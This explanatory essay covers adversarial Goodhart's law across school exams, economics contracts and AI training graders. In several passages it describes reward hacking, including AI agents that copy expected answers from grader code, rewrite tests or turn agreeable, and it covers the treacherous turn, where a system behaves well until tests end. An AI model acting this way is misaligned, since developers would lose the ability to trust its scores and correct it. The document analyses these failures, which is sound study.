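# Adversarial Goodhart: agents that exploit the measures used to judge them

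## Goals, measures and those who are measured

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a measure breaks down because an agent with other aims responds to its use. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in the 1970s about governments that use statistics to guide policy. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, added the term "adversarial" in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which sorts the ways measures break down into four kinds. The problem occurs in schools, companies, search engines and the training of AI systems, where people who cannot observe what they want have to judge others by something they can observe.

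Suppose an education ministry wants children to understand mathematics. It can't observe understanding directly, so it sets a national exam and pays each school according to its pupils' average score. In an earlier trial with no money at stake, the schools with high averages were the ones where children understood most. Once the head teachers learn the funding rule, one hires a better mathematics teacher, another spends the spring term on last year's questions, a third persuades the weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day, and a fourth changes wrong answers on the answer sheets that evening. The average rises at all four schools, but the ministry can count on children understanding more only at the school that hired the better teacher.

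The children's understanding is the *goal*, what the person or body doing the judging wants, whether or not anyone can observe it. The average score is the *measure*, the observable quantity that stands in for the goal. Many writers call it a proxy or a metric. The ministry is the *principal*, the party that sets the measure and acts on it. Schools and their heads are *agents*, as is any other person, firm or AI system whose conduct affects the measure. An agent who raises the score in ways that don't serve the goal is *gaming* the measure.

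*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts this into symbols, using "regulator" for the principal. Each possible state of the world, s, has a true value to the principal, G(s), and a score, M(s). The principal cannot act on G, so it picks a cutoff c and accepts only the states where M(s) is at least c. For example, a ministry that funds every school with an average score of 60 or more sets c = 60. *Optimization* is any process that pushes towards higher values of M. The simplest way to push harder is to raise the cutoff. The ministry could also pay schools more per point, which leaves them to find ways to raise their scores.

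Stricter selection on a score does not always do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for the case where the score is the goal plus an error and the principal keeps an ever smaller share of top scorers. The effect depends on how common extreme values are. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, most top scorers do well on the goal itself, and stricter selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, the link between score and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, and stricter selection becomes useless. Past that point the link turns negative, and each further tightening leaves the principal with less of what it wanted. A head teacher who corrects answer sheets can produce at will the enormous errors that honest marking mistakes rarely cause, so gaming can push a ministry from the harmless case towards the harmful one without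 any change in the exam.

Goodhart's law, from 1975, holds that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". It is better known in a later, looser wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

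The loose wording leaves out why the measure fails. Garrabrant's four variants are four different reasons, and the exam can fail for any of them:

- Regressional Goodhart: the school at the top of the table got there partly by teaching well and partly by luck on the day, so its pupils understand less than their score suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart: scores track teaching across ordinary schools, but the very highest averages come from schools so selective that the score reflects whom they admitted and hardly at all what they taught.
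- Causal Goodhart: the ministry notices that children who understand mathematics score well, gives every school a course in exam technique, and gets higher scores with no more understanding, because the understanding had been producing the scores.
- Adversarial Goodhart: heads who want the money learn how the ministry awards it and raise their scores by the cheapest means, so a high score stops being a sign of understanding.

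Only the adversarial variant requires someone who gains from a misleading score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the variants often occur together. All of them can affect a single exam in the same year.

### How a language model learns from a grader

Developers of AI systems use something very like the ministry's exam in training their models. A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, determines the probabilities. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts existing text well. At that stage the model writes fluently but may not answer the question it is asked. Developers then use post-training to change the kinds of answer the model tends to give, and one of the main methods is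 reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of a service the company is winding down, describes the training procedure. The software takes a prompt from a prepared set and samples several answers from the model. A *grader* scores each answer. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

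Some versions of this training compare each answer's score with the mean score of all the answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, their mean is 0.5, so training pushes the model towards the last answer and away from the other three. An error that adds the same amount to all four scores therefore changes nothing, but an error that favours one style of answer over another trains the model towards that style.

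The goal is not part of this loop. If the grader gives higher marks to answers that sound confident, training produces a model that sounds confident, even if nobody intends it. The guide warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, since there is no good answer to reinforce. It also advises making tasks hard to guess, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Flaws in a grader should work the same way. Training cannot reinforce a trick until some sampled answer contains it, but from then on the trick earns the same reward as a right answer.

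A grader can be almost anything that returns a number. OpenAI's documentation lists exact text matches, measures of text similarity, small programs and other language models, all of which return a grade between 0 and 1. One example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score comes from an exact match on a short verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half comes from a second language model that rates the explanation on a five-step scale. The rating is more open to dispute than the exact match because it depends on the second model's judgment of what makes a good explanation.

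For open-ended work, developers increasingly have a model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points for faults, and divides the sum by the total of the positive points. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking what medicines they take, and minus 4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance, doesn't ask about medicines and states a wrong dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on a model's judgment of whether the answer meets each criterion.

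Human judgment enters most often through a *reward model*. People cannot score every answer in a long training run, so developers show them pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a separate model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

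If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the figure is about 88%. Once the predictions are good enough, the reward model replaces people as the grader. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the procedure's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as recent machine learning.

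Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the model they started with. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers and has little basis for scoring answers unlike them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a model toward such unfamiliar answers, where surface features come to dominate the score. This problem is called extremal Goodhart, and the penalty is meant to limit it.

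Wang and colleagues argue that every common kind of grader has this kind of gap. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number. An AI judge passes on its blind spots. A program that checks final answers in mathematics or code gives full marks for a correct result however the model arrived at it. They call the outcome *reward hacking*, in which training shifts the model towards answers that score well but serve the true objective worse.

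Plesner and colleagues tested whether a more accurate grader always trains a better model. They screened 52 language models, chose twelve as candidate graders, and used these to train small models (1.7 to 8 billion weights) on medical, legal and financial questions. Three of the strongest commercial models then marked the results and also served as the reference for each grader's accuracy. On average, an inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, gave results within about one point in a hundred of the best grader tested. Grading with it cost roughly 1% of what the reference models would have cost.

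Accuracy did matter at the bottom of the range, where the weakest grader left the smallest student worse than it had been before training. Among more accurate graders, it predicted the student's results poorly. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and another model, Qwen3 8B, agreed with the references about equally well, both with an F1 score (a standard index of agreement from 0 to 1) of about 0.76. Yet training with Gemma gave some of the best results in the study, while training with Qwen3 8B left the student below its starting point. Plesner and colleagues do not claim to know why, but they note that they measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, whereas the answers a grader has to mark change as the student learns. The ministry's trial run had the same weakness, since it tested the exam on schools that had no reason yet to change what they did. The finding is also limited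 because the references are themselves models, so a student that had learned to exploit a bias they share with its grader would look like a good student.

### Who does the gaming

Some of the parties who might exploit a measure are outsiders whom the principal does not employ and often does not know. A publisher who sells cramming books built around the exam's recurring questions has no dealings with the ministry, but the books still change what the scores mean. Similarly, a website owner might hide a line of text on a page to sway an AI system that ranks pages.

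Others depend on the measure for their pay or their careers, like the head teachers. One example, from the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, is a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, which leads a researcher to split one paper into three. Here the principal has some power over the terms, since it can rewrite the contract, send in an auditor or stop paying by results. Economists have worked out in some detail when each of those is worthwhile.

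The remaining possibility is that the gaming comes from the thing being optimized. In the school example this would be the pupil, if years of marks alone had formed the pupil's habits of mind. In AI it is the model under training. A publisher or a head teacher has aims before the measure is introduced and manipulates the measure to serve them, whereas a model gets many of its dispositions from the measure. It can therefore come to exploit a grader without having any aim that conflicts with the developer's. A model that writes long answers because long answers scored well needs no notion that a grader exists. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" both for that and for a model that rewrites the tests meant to check its code, but it is doubtful that one term should cover both. Manheim and Garrabrant keep the word "adversarial" for cases where an agent with different goals from the principal's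 causes the collapse, and padding an answer does not obviously qualify.

Garrabrant's essay describes an AI system that does what people want while it is too weak to take over, and then does what it wants. The measure would be good behaviour in training, and the system would have its own reasons for scoring well on it. A ministry that suspects a head teacher of gaming an exam can send an inspector to judge the school without relying on exam results. Developers who suspect a model of gaming its training can also test it in other ways, but if they then train the model on what they find, the new test becomes another measure for the model to exploit.

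## What makes a failure of measurement adversarial

Whether a model that pads its answers is its developers' adversary depends on what "adversarial" means. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant defines the term by incentives. A principal who optimizes for a measure gives other agents a reason to tie their own goals to it, and once they do, a high score no longer indicates that the principal is getting what they wanted. For example, an aspiring basketball player may lie about his height because scouts pick tall players.

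In Garrabrant's abstract version, a principal and an agent want different things and draw on the same limited resources, so more for one tends to mean less for the other. If the agent knows the measure, it gains by making high scores occur where it does well, which is mostly where the principal does badly. The agent therefore needs a conflicting goal, knowledge of the measure and some influence over what scores highly. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. That fits the law's setting, since governments try to steer economies full of people who watch what governments do.

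An adversary can also tamper with a few top-scoring cases more easily than with all of them. If a scholarship goes to the ten best of ten thousand candidates, cheats can take every place with ten forged papers. They would need five thousand if it went to the top half.

### When the agent has its own motive

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures into two kinds, according to where the agent's motive comes from. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has goals of its own that the principal doesn't know about or doesn't worry about enough. In *cobra effects*, the principal creates the motive by rewarding the agent for raising the measure.

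Their main model of misalignment, which they name after Campbell's law, has two lines:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The principal's measure, M_R, is its goal, G_R, plus X, where X is everything else that affects the score. The agent has its own goal, G_A, and its own measure, M_A. The agent learns how the principal measures things, then keeps only the states of the world where M_A is high. The principal chooses the states that score highest on M_R from those that remain.

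The agent multiplies its goal by the principal's error, which may seem odd when it could simply pick the states it likes. Suppose the education ministry will adopt whichever mathematics courses score best in a trial, and a publisher decides which of its courses to enter. G_R is how much children understand after taking a course, X is how closely the course coaches them for the exam, and G_A is the publisher's profit. Let X and G_A each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The publisher enters only the courses for which G_A · X = 1.

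| Profit (G_A) | Coaching (X) | G_A · X | What the publisher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | enters the course |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | holds it back |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | holds it back |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | enters the course |

The list of entries looks impartial because half the courses in the trial would lose the publisher money. But the unprofitable entries are the ones that coach badly, so the ministry won't choose them. Among courses that teach equally well, the ministry picks those with X = +1, and every one of them has G_A = +1, so it selects the profitable courses on the publisher's behalf. If the publisher had entered everything, half of the ministry's choices would have been unprofitable.

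In this simple version the ministry still gets as much understanding as before, but it does worse when the quantities can take any value. A product of two numbers is large when both are far from zero, so an agent that selects for a high G_A · X also selects for extreme values of X, in either direction. Suppose G_R, G_A and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between the principal's measure and its goal is then 0.71. If the agent keeps only the states where G_A · X is above 1, about a tenth of them, the variance of X rises to about 2.3. The correlation falls to 0.55, and a high score depends more on coaching and less on understanding than it did before.

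Manheim and Garrabrant state that the correlation between G_A and G_A · X is zero over the full set of states whenever X is normally distributed, but X must also have a mean of zero. If X and G_A are independent, the covariance between G_A and G_A · X equals the mean of X times the variance of G_A. If three-quarters of the publisher's courses coach well, the mean of X and the correlation are both 0.5, and three-quarters of the entries are profitable. The publisher's method still works, but an auditor could now see the bias from the list of entries alone.

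### When the principal supplies the motive

A cobra effect begins when the principal rewards the agent for doing well on a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the principal's measure, G_A + M_R. Head teachers who wanted a quiet life still want one, but now they also want points.

In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the score that the principal had overlooked or that had never varied before. Altering answer sheets is an example, since nobody had done it during the ministry's trial. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects. For example, a head who admits only the pupils most likely to score high causes an extremal failure.

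The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the money. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) notes that there is little historical evidence for the story. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traces it through newspapers and government archives. Madras did begin paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872, and within a year had paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it restricted the bounty to cobras and halved it. A newspaper reported that year that some people allegedly bred cobras for the reward, but doubted that anyone would need to when wild snakes were so plentiful.

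In 1887 the Bombay government asked naturalists whether people were breeding snakes for the bounty. The naturalists called this "highly improbable". They thought the rumour came from villagers who collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward. The Society, which campaigns against the term "cobra effect", found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. This doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra, but the documents the Society quotes make the story very doubtful.

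An unexpected way of raising a score is gaming only if it fails to serve the goal. The egg collectors raised the count by a method the officials had not planned, but the naturalists wanted to encourage them because each hatchling they handed in meant one fewer venomous snake in the wild.

### Failures among many agents

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the scheme to many people and programs that pursue their own measures in the same market or network. The list has five kinds of failure:

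- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Researchers who compete for the same funds spend time on applications that they could have spent on research.
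- Adversarial optimization: an opponent understands how its victim makes decisions and steers towards situations the victim handles badly. A trader makes real trades to start a price movement, draws others into buying or selling, and profits from the change in price.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. A trader posts orders, lets other traders react to them, and quickly cancels.
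- Goal co-option: an opponent gets control of the computer its victim runs on and alters the victim's goal, data or output directly.

Stopping the two traders requires different countermeasures, even though they may have the same victim. A stock exchange could catch the cancelled orders by checking which orders are genuine. The same check would not stop the trader whose purchases were real, because the victim saw a true change in the market and misread it.

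Manheim does not require malice for a multi-agent failure, and the pricing programs had none. Only the last three kinds on the list involve an opponent.

### Cases at the border

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition depends on who acts as well as on what they do. If a teacher changes marks in a gradebook that only she uses to judge her pupils' learning, they call the failure causal, because the person using the measure has set it directly and cut its link to the goal. If the teacher is an agent whom someone else judges by those marks, they treat the same act as adversarial. The same distinction seems to apply to drilling test technique. A teacher who drills her class because she thinks raising their marks will improve their mathematics has made a mistake about causes, but the same lesson would be adversarial if she gave it because the ministry pays by results.

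People can also weaken a measure without hostility to the person who uses it. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes someone whose growing power leads others to give way in arguments. If that person takes agreement as a sign of being right, the sign becomes less reliable, though nobody set out to deceive.

It's harder still to say who the adversary is when nobody responds to the measure at all. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a hundred laboratories that never cheat. The labs test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and they can publish a new finding only if it is positive. A lab recognizes a true hypothesis with probability W, its power. It mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one with probability

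α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

where e, from 1 to 100, is the effort the lab puts into careful methods. Effort takes time, so the chance that a lab starts a new study in a given period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Every lab begins with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which makes α equal to 0.05. In each period an old lab closes, and a lab with a strong publication record founds a successor that inherits its methods with small random changes.

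With these numbers, careless labs publish more. At the starting level of effort, 12.5% of studies of new hypotheses give a positive result, and 36% of those results are false. At the lowest level, 68% give a positive result, and 88% of those are false. A lab at the lowest level also runs more studies, so it publishes almost nine times as many papers as a lab at the starting level. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell over the generations and false findings increased. Effort still fell to its lowest level when half of all studies repeated earlier work, even though the original lab's penalty for a failed replication was a hundred times its reward for the paper.

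*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in how labs chose studies to replicate, but the main conclusion still held after the error was corrected. A simulation can only show that selection is enough to ruin methods. Smaldino and McElreath expect that in real science some researchers respond to incentives on purpose while others do their best with bad habits that happened to succeed, and they say the evidence isn't enough to tell the two apart. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) argues that the process needs only competition for jobs and promotions in which exploitable metrics bring success. Manheim lists this process under accidental steering.

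One of Garrabrant's examples is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer could run in full. It considers every program that would have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts whatever the weighted programs predict. The measure of a program is thus its past accuracy and brevity. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that some of these programs would contain adversaries. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. Life might evolve there, and its inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere relies on this method for important decisions. They could then make their program predict correctly for a long time, which keeps its weight high, and predict falsely when doing so would serve their ends.

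One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns against its user must be longer than one that only predicts well, and so must carry less weight. Xu replies that the change adds no length, because the inhabitants think of it themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to accept that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but still doubts that it holds in practice. The other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants would need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. A real machine could only approximate the method, so the argument might not apply to it.

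Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue more generally in *Embedded Agency* that, even without simulated universes, a search over a large and varied enough set of candidates may include agents that respond to the measure the search uses. These agents are hard to find by testing because they have reason to behave well until the tests are over. Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014).

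Researchers who train language models disagree about which failures of measurement count as adversarial. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) reserved the term for a model that actively manipulates its reward model, and judged the models of that time too weak to do so. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it whenever an optimizer actively exploits the gap between measure and goal. This definition covers an AI agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work and copies out the expected answers. It also covers a model that agrees with its users too readily because training rewarded agreement. In that case, the paper treats the training signal itself as the adversary. But a model can be too agreeable, or pad its answers, without knowing that anything graded it.

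### The dispute over the category

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a LessWrong post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful, and that Garrabrant defines this category by agents but defines the regressional and extremal kinds, and perhaps the causal kind, by statistics. Mixing definitions this way makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or leave gaps. By the time of the post, its author had largely accepted the mixture as the best anyone could do and had decided the category was worth keeping, but wanted to divide it further. One suggestion was to separate cases where an agent corrupts the information the principal receives, as when executives with bonuses tied to earnings inflate the accounts.

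Manheim replied in the comments that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. When a head teacher changes answer sheets, the score loses its causal link to understanding, just as it would if the ministry had changed the sheets by mistake. On this view, the other three labels describe how the link between measure and goal broke, while "adversarial" describes who broke it and why, so overlap between the labels isn't a flaw in the scheme. The broad category still needs dividing, though.

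*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further and treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, whatever the agents intend. It interprets earlier research as showing that the gap between measure and goal widens as optimization gets stronger, with or without intent. The flaw does lie in the evaluator, since an exam that repeats its questions is weak whether or not anyone exploits it. But intent affects how well a repair works. Luck doesn't change when the ministry marks down the top schools a little to allow for it, whereas heads who cheat will learn to leave fewer corrections if the ministry marks down schools with suspicious patterns of them.

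### Would the conduct change if the measure changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to settle many of these cases by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its price. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

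Their definition concerns agency in general, but applied to measures it suggests asking whether the agent would act differently if the measure changed and the agent knew about it. The goal has to stay the same, so that any change in behaviour is a response to the measure. Suppose the ministry still wants children to understand mathematics but replaces its written exam with an interview. A head who spent the spring on last year's questions will drop them and look for a way to rehearse interviews. An honest head might also respond, by giving pupils more practice at explaining their reasoning aloud, and they may understand more as a result. A change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the failure is adversarial. It is adversarial if the behaviour that depends on the measure raises the score without serving the goal.

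The inhabitants of Xu's simulated universe would pass this test for an adversary, because they predict accurately only as long as accuracy gives them influence. The simulated laboratories would fail it, because no lab in the model would change its methods if universities began hiring for careful work. The population would still adapt to the measure, because careful labs would found more successors until, after many generations, most labs were careful.

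Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for machines. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They also count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the model it produces, whose weights no longer change. By this standard, a model that pads its answers because long answers once scored well is not an adversary, because it will keep padding them if the developers switch to a grader that prefers short answers, until they retrain it. But a model that reads a description of its grader and adjusts its answers accordingly does respond to the measure, even with its weights fixed. Experimenters can test for this by telling a model that its grader rewards something else.

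## Paying agents by results: principal-agent theory

Economists assume that people respond to whatever determines their pay, and ask how a principal should set pay given that response. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) traces his interest in the question to his first job. When he was 23, a large Finnish company sent him round its factories to collect data for a computer model that would guide its investment. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give him to get their own plans funded. He advised the company to drop the project.

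Principal-agent theory usually starts with *moral hazard*, or hidden action, in which the principal cannot see what the agent does after taking the job. (Adverse selection, or hidden information, concerns what the agent already knows when the deal is made, as when a used-car seller knows the car is faulty.) In the basic model, the agent dislikes effort and chooses how much to make, e. The result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck and measurement error. The principal sees x but not e, and offers a contract that pays the agent s(x).

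A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work harder. Pay that rises with x provides one, but it also makes the agent's income depend on luck. Most people would take a certain £50 over an even chance of £100 or nothing, so the principal has to pay most agents extra to bear the risk. An agent who didn't mind risk could pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything the work brought in.

Suppose the agent can work at only two levels, high or low, and the principal wants high effort. For every result x, the best contract satisfies

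1/u′(s(x)) = a + b[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′(s) is how much the agent values a little more money when already earning s, f_L(x) and f_H(x) are how likely x is under low and high effort, and a and b are positive constants. People value extra money less as they get richer, so the left side rises with pay. The agent therefore gets a bonus for results that are more likely under high effort and a pay cut for results that are more likely under low effort, as if the principal were using the result to infer how hard the agent worked. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal in the model already knows that the agent will choose high effort, having designed the contract to ensure it.

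### Which signals belong in a contract

In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell each published a result now called the *informativeness principle*. Basing pay on a second signal, y, as well as x improves the contract if and only if y carries information about the agent's action that x does not. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition.

In burglary insurance, for example, suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. The householder should then pay a fixed amount towards any burglary and the insurer should cover the rest, because the size of the loss is no evidence of how careful the householder was. The principle can also favour signals that the agent doesn't control. If every school's average drops in the same year, the exam was probably harder, so the education ministry can judge a head teacher better by comparing the school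 with others.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom later found conditions under which the best contract is a straight line, s = αx + β, so that the agent keeps the same share α of every extra unit of output. The best share is

α = 1/(1 + ρσ²c″)

where ρ is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and c″ is how quickly further effort becomes more costly. If ρ and c″ are both 1, the agent should keep half of each extra unit when the variance is 1, and only a fifth when it is 4. Noise alone is therefore a reason for weak incentives.

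Pay that rises in proportion to results also gives agents less to exploit than a bonus for reaching a target. A salesperson with a monthly bonus target has reason to delay sales until next month once she has met the target or can no longer reach it. With a constant commission, she earns the same for a sale whenever she makes it.

Unlike the head teachers, who have many more options, the agent in this model decides only how hard to work, so the principal never loses by using an informative signal.

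### Several tasks, some of them unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who divides time among several tasks. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what the tests covered. Both can be right, because paying for one task can raise total effort while drawing time away from the others.

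One of their results concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worth nothing to the owner without at least some of that care. An hour spent on care takes the builder as much effort as an hour spent on finishing on time, and the builder enjoys the work enough to do some of it without any incentive.

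On a fixed wage, the builder does that amount of work and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more by spending every hour on finishing sooner, so care gets no time and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would make the builder work less and ignore the schedule. The best contract is therefore the fixed wage, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly and the builder doesn't mind risk.

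The assumptions are strong. In practice tasks seldom compete hour for hour, and few jobs become worthless when one quality is missing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how quickly extra effort on one task becomes more costly as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the agent does more of that same task. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, the agent should get half of what the measured work is worth. If the ratio is instead −½, because practice at arithmetic makes problem-solving easier to teach, the agent should get one and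 a half times what it is worth.

An employer can therefore encourage unmeasured work by paying less for whatever competes with it. The employer can also split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with high commission and another worker the rest with weak incentives. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, analyse a similar arrangement for AI, in which a designer gives copies of one model different rewards and combines their outputs. They prove that under some conditions the combination can achieve what no single reward could get from one copy.

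The theory fits some evidence about how firms pay people. Studies of American electronics companies in the 1980s found that the companies tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. But those studies came out before the multitask model, and Holmström describes a later version of the model as an attempt to explain their findings, so they are not an independent test of it.

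### An exact measure of the wrong thing

Even a noise-free measure can distort effort. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines contracts that pay the agent for something other than the principal's objective. These contracts generally fail to produce the ideal effort even when the agent doesn't mind risk, and how badly they fail depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

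Holmström gives a simple model. The principal values only real work, e₁, but the score is x = e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is manipulation. For example, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales goals. Suppose each kind of effort costs the agent half its square, and the principal pays α per point. The agent then does α units of each, and the value of the real work minus the total cost of effort is α − α².

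If the principal pays the full value of a point (α = 1), the net gain is zero, because the cost of the manipulation equals the net value of the real work. The best rate is α = ½, which gives a net gain of ¼. In the ideal case, with one unit of real work and no manipulation, the net gain would be ½.

Weak incentives are best here even though luck plays no part in the score. A higher rate of pay raises both real work and the score, so a principal who checked only whether the two rise together would see nothing wrong. The harm is the cost of the manipulation, which the principal ends up paying. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that, with a suitable cost of manipulation, the best rate of pay is the same as in their model with noise. An outsider who sees weak incentives at a firm therefore can't tell whether the firm was responding to manipulation or to noise.

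### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. The developer is the principal, the AI model is the agent, and the tasks are the different qualities of its work, such as accuracy or brevity. They argue that reward hacking is an *equilibrium*, meaning the agent's best response to the way developers evaluate it, and that fixing one instance therefore tends to produce another. They state five axioms:

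1. The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality does.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When an agent can combine tools, each tool adds a quality to check, and so does some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

Their Proposition 1 uses the first four, plus a separately stated assumption that the agent acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. The agent gives a quality of true importance w the weight (1 − λ)w if the evaluation does not measure it, and λr + (1 − λ)w if it does, where r is the quality's weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's goal, which the agent has partly adopted.

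Under Proposition 1, the agent puts no more effort into unmeasured qualities than the principal would want, and usually less, so the work is worth less than it could be. In the proof, the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. Since total effort is fixed, the unmeasured qualities lose effort to the measured ones.

An agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable tasks, each with w = 1, and each task's output is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only the first task and gives it a reward weight of 2, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weight is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on the first task and 0.5 on the second. With square-root output, the agent does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, 2.25 to 0.25, so it spends 9 units on the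 measured task and 1 on the other. The principal gets √9 + √1 = 4, which is 10.6% less than the 2√5, or about 4.47, that an even split would have given.

That loss is measured against an ideal, so it does not show that the developer would do better without the measure. In the formula, an agent with no measured task would split its effort perfectly, but this relies on Wang and Huang's assumptions that it already values the tasks in the right proportions and would still spend all 10 units. If removing the measure cut total effort to 6 units, even a perfect split would be worth only 2√3, or about 3.46. In this example, the measure is worth having whenever the agent would otherwise spend fewer than 8 units.

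The second axiom is also broader than the proof. It allows any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the quality has, but the proof covers only evaluations that omit some qualities entirely. Suppose the grader reports only the sum of the two outputs. An agent that maximizes this sum splits its effort evenly, and there is no distortion. A single score can rank answers exactly as the principal would even though, as Wang and Huang argue, it discards most of the information about the separate qualities. The difficulty is finding such a score, and Baker faced the same problem.

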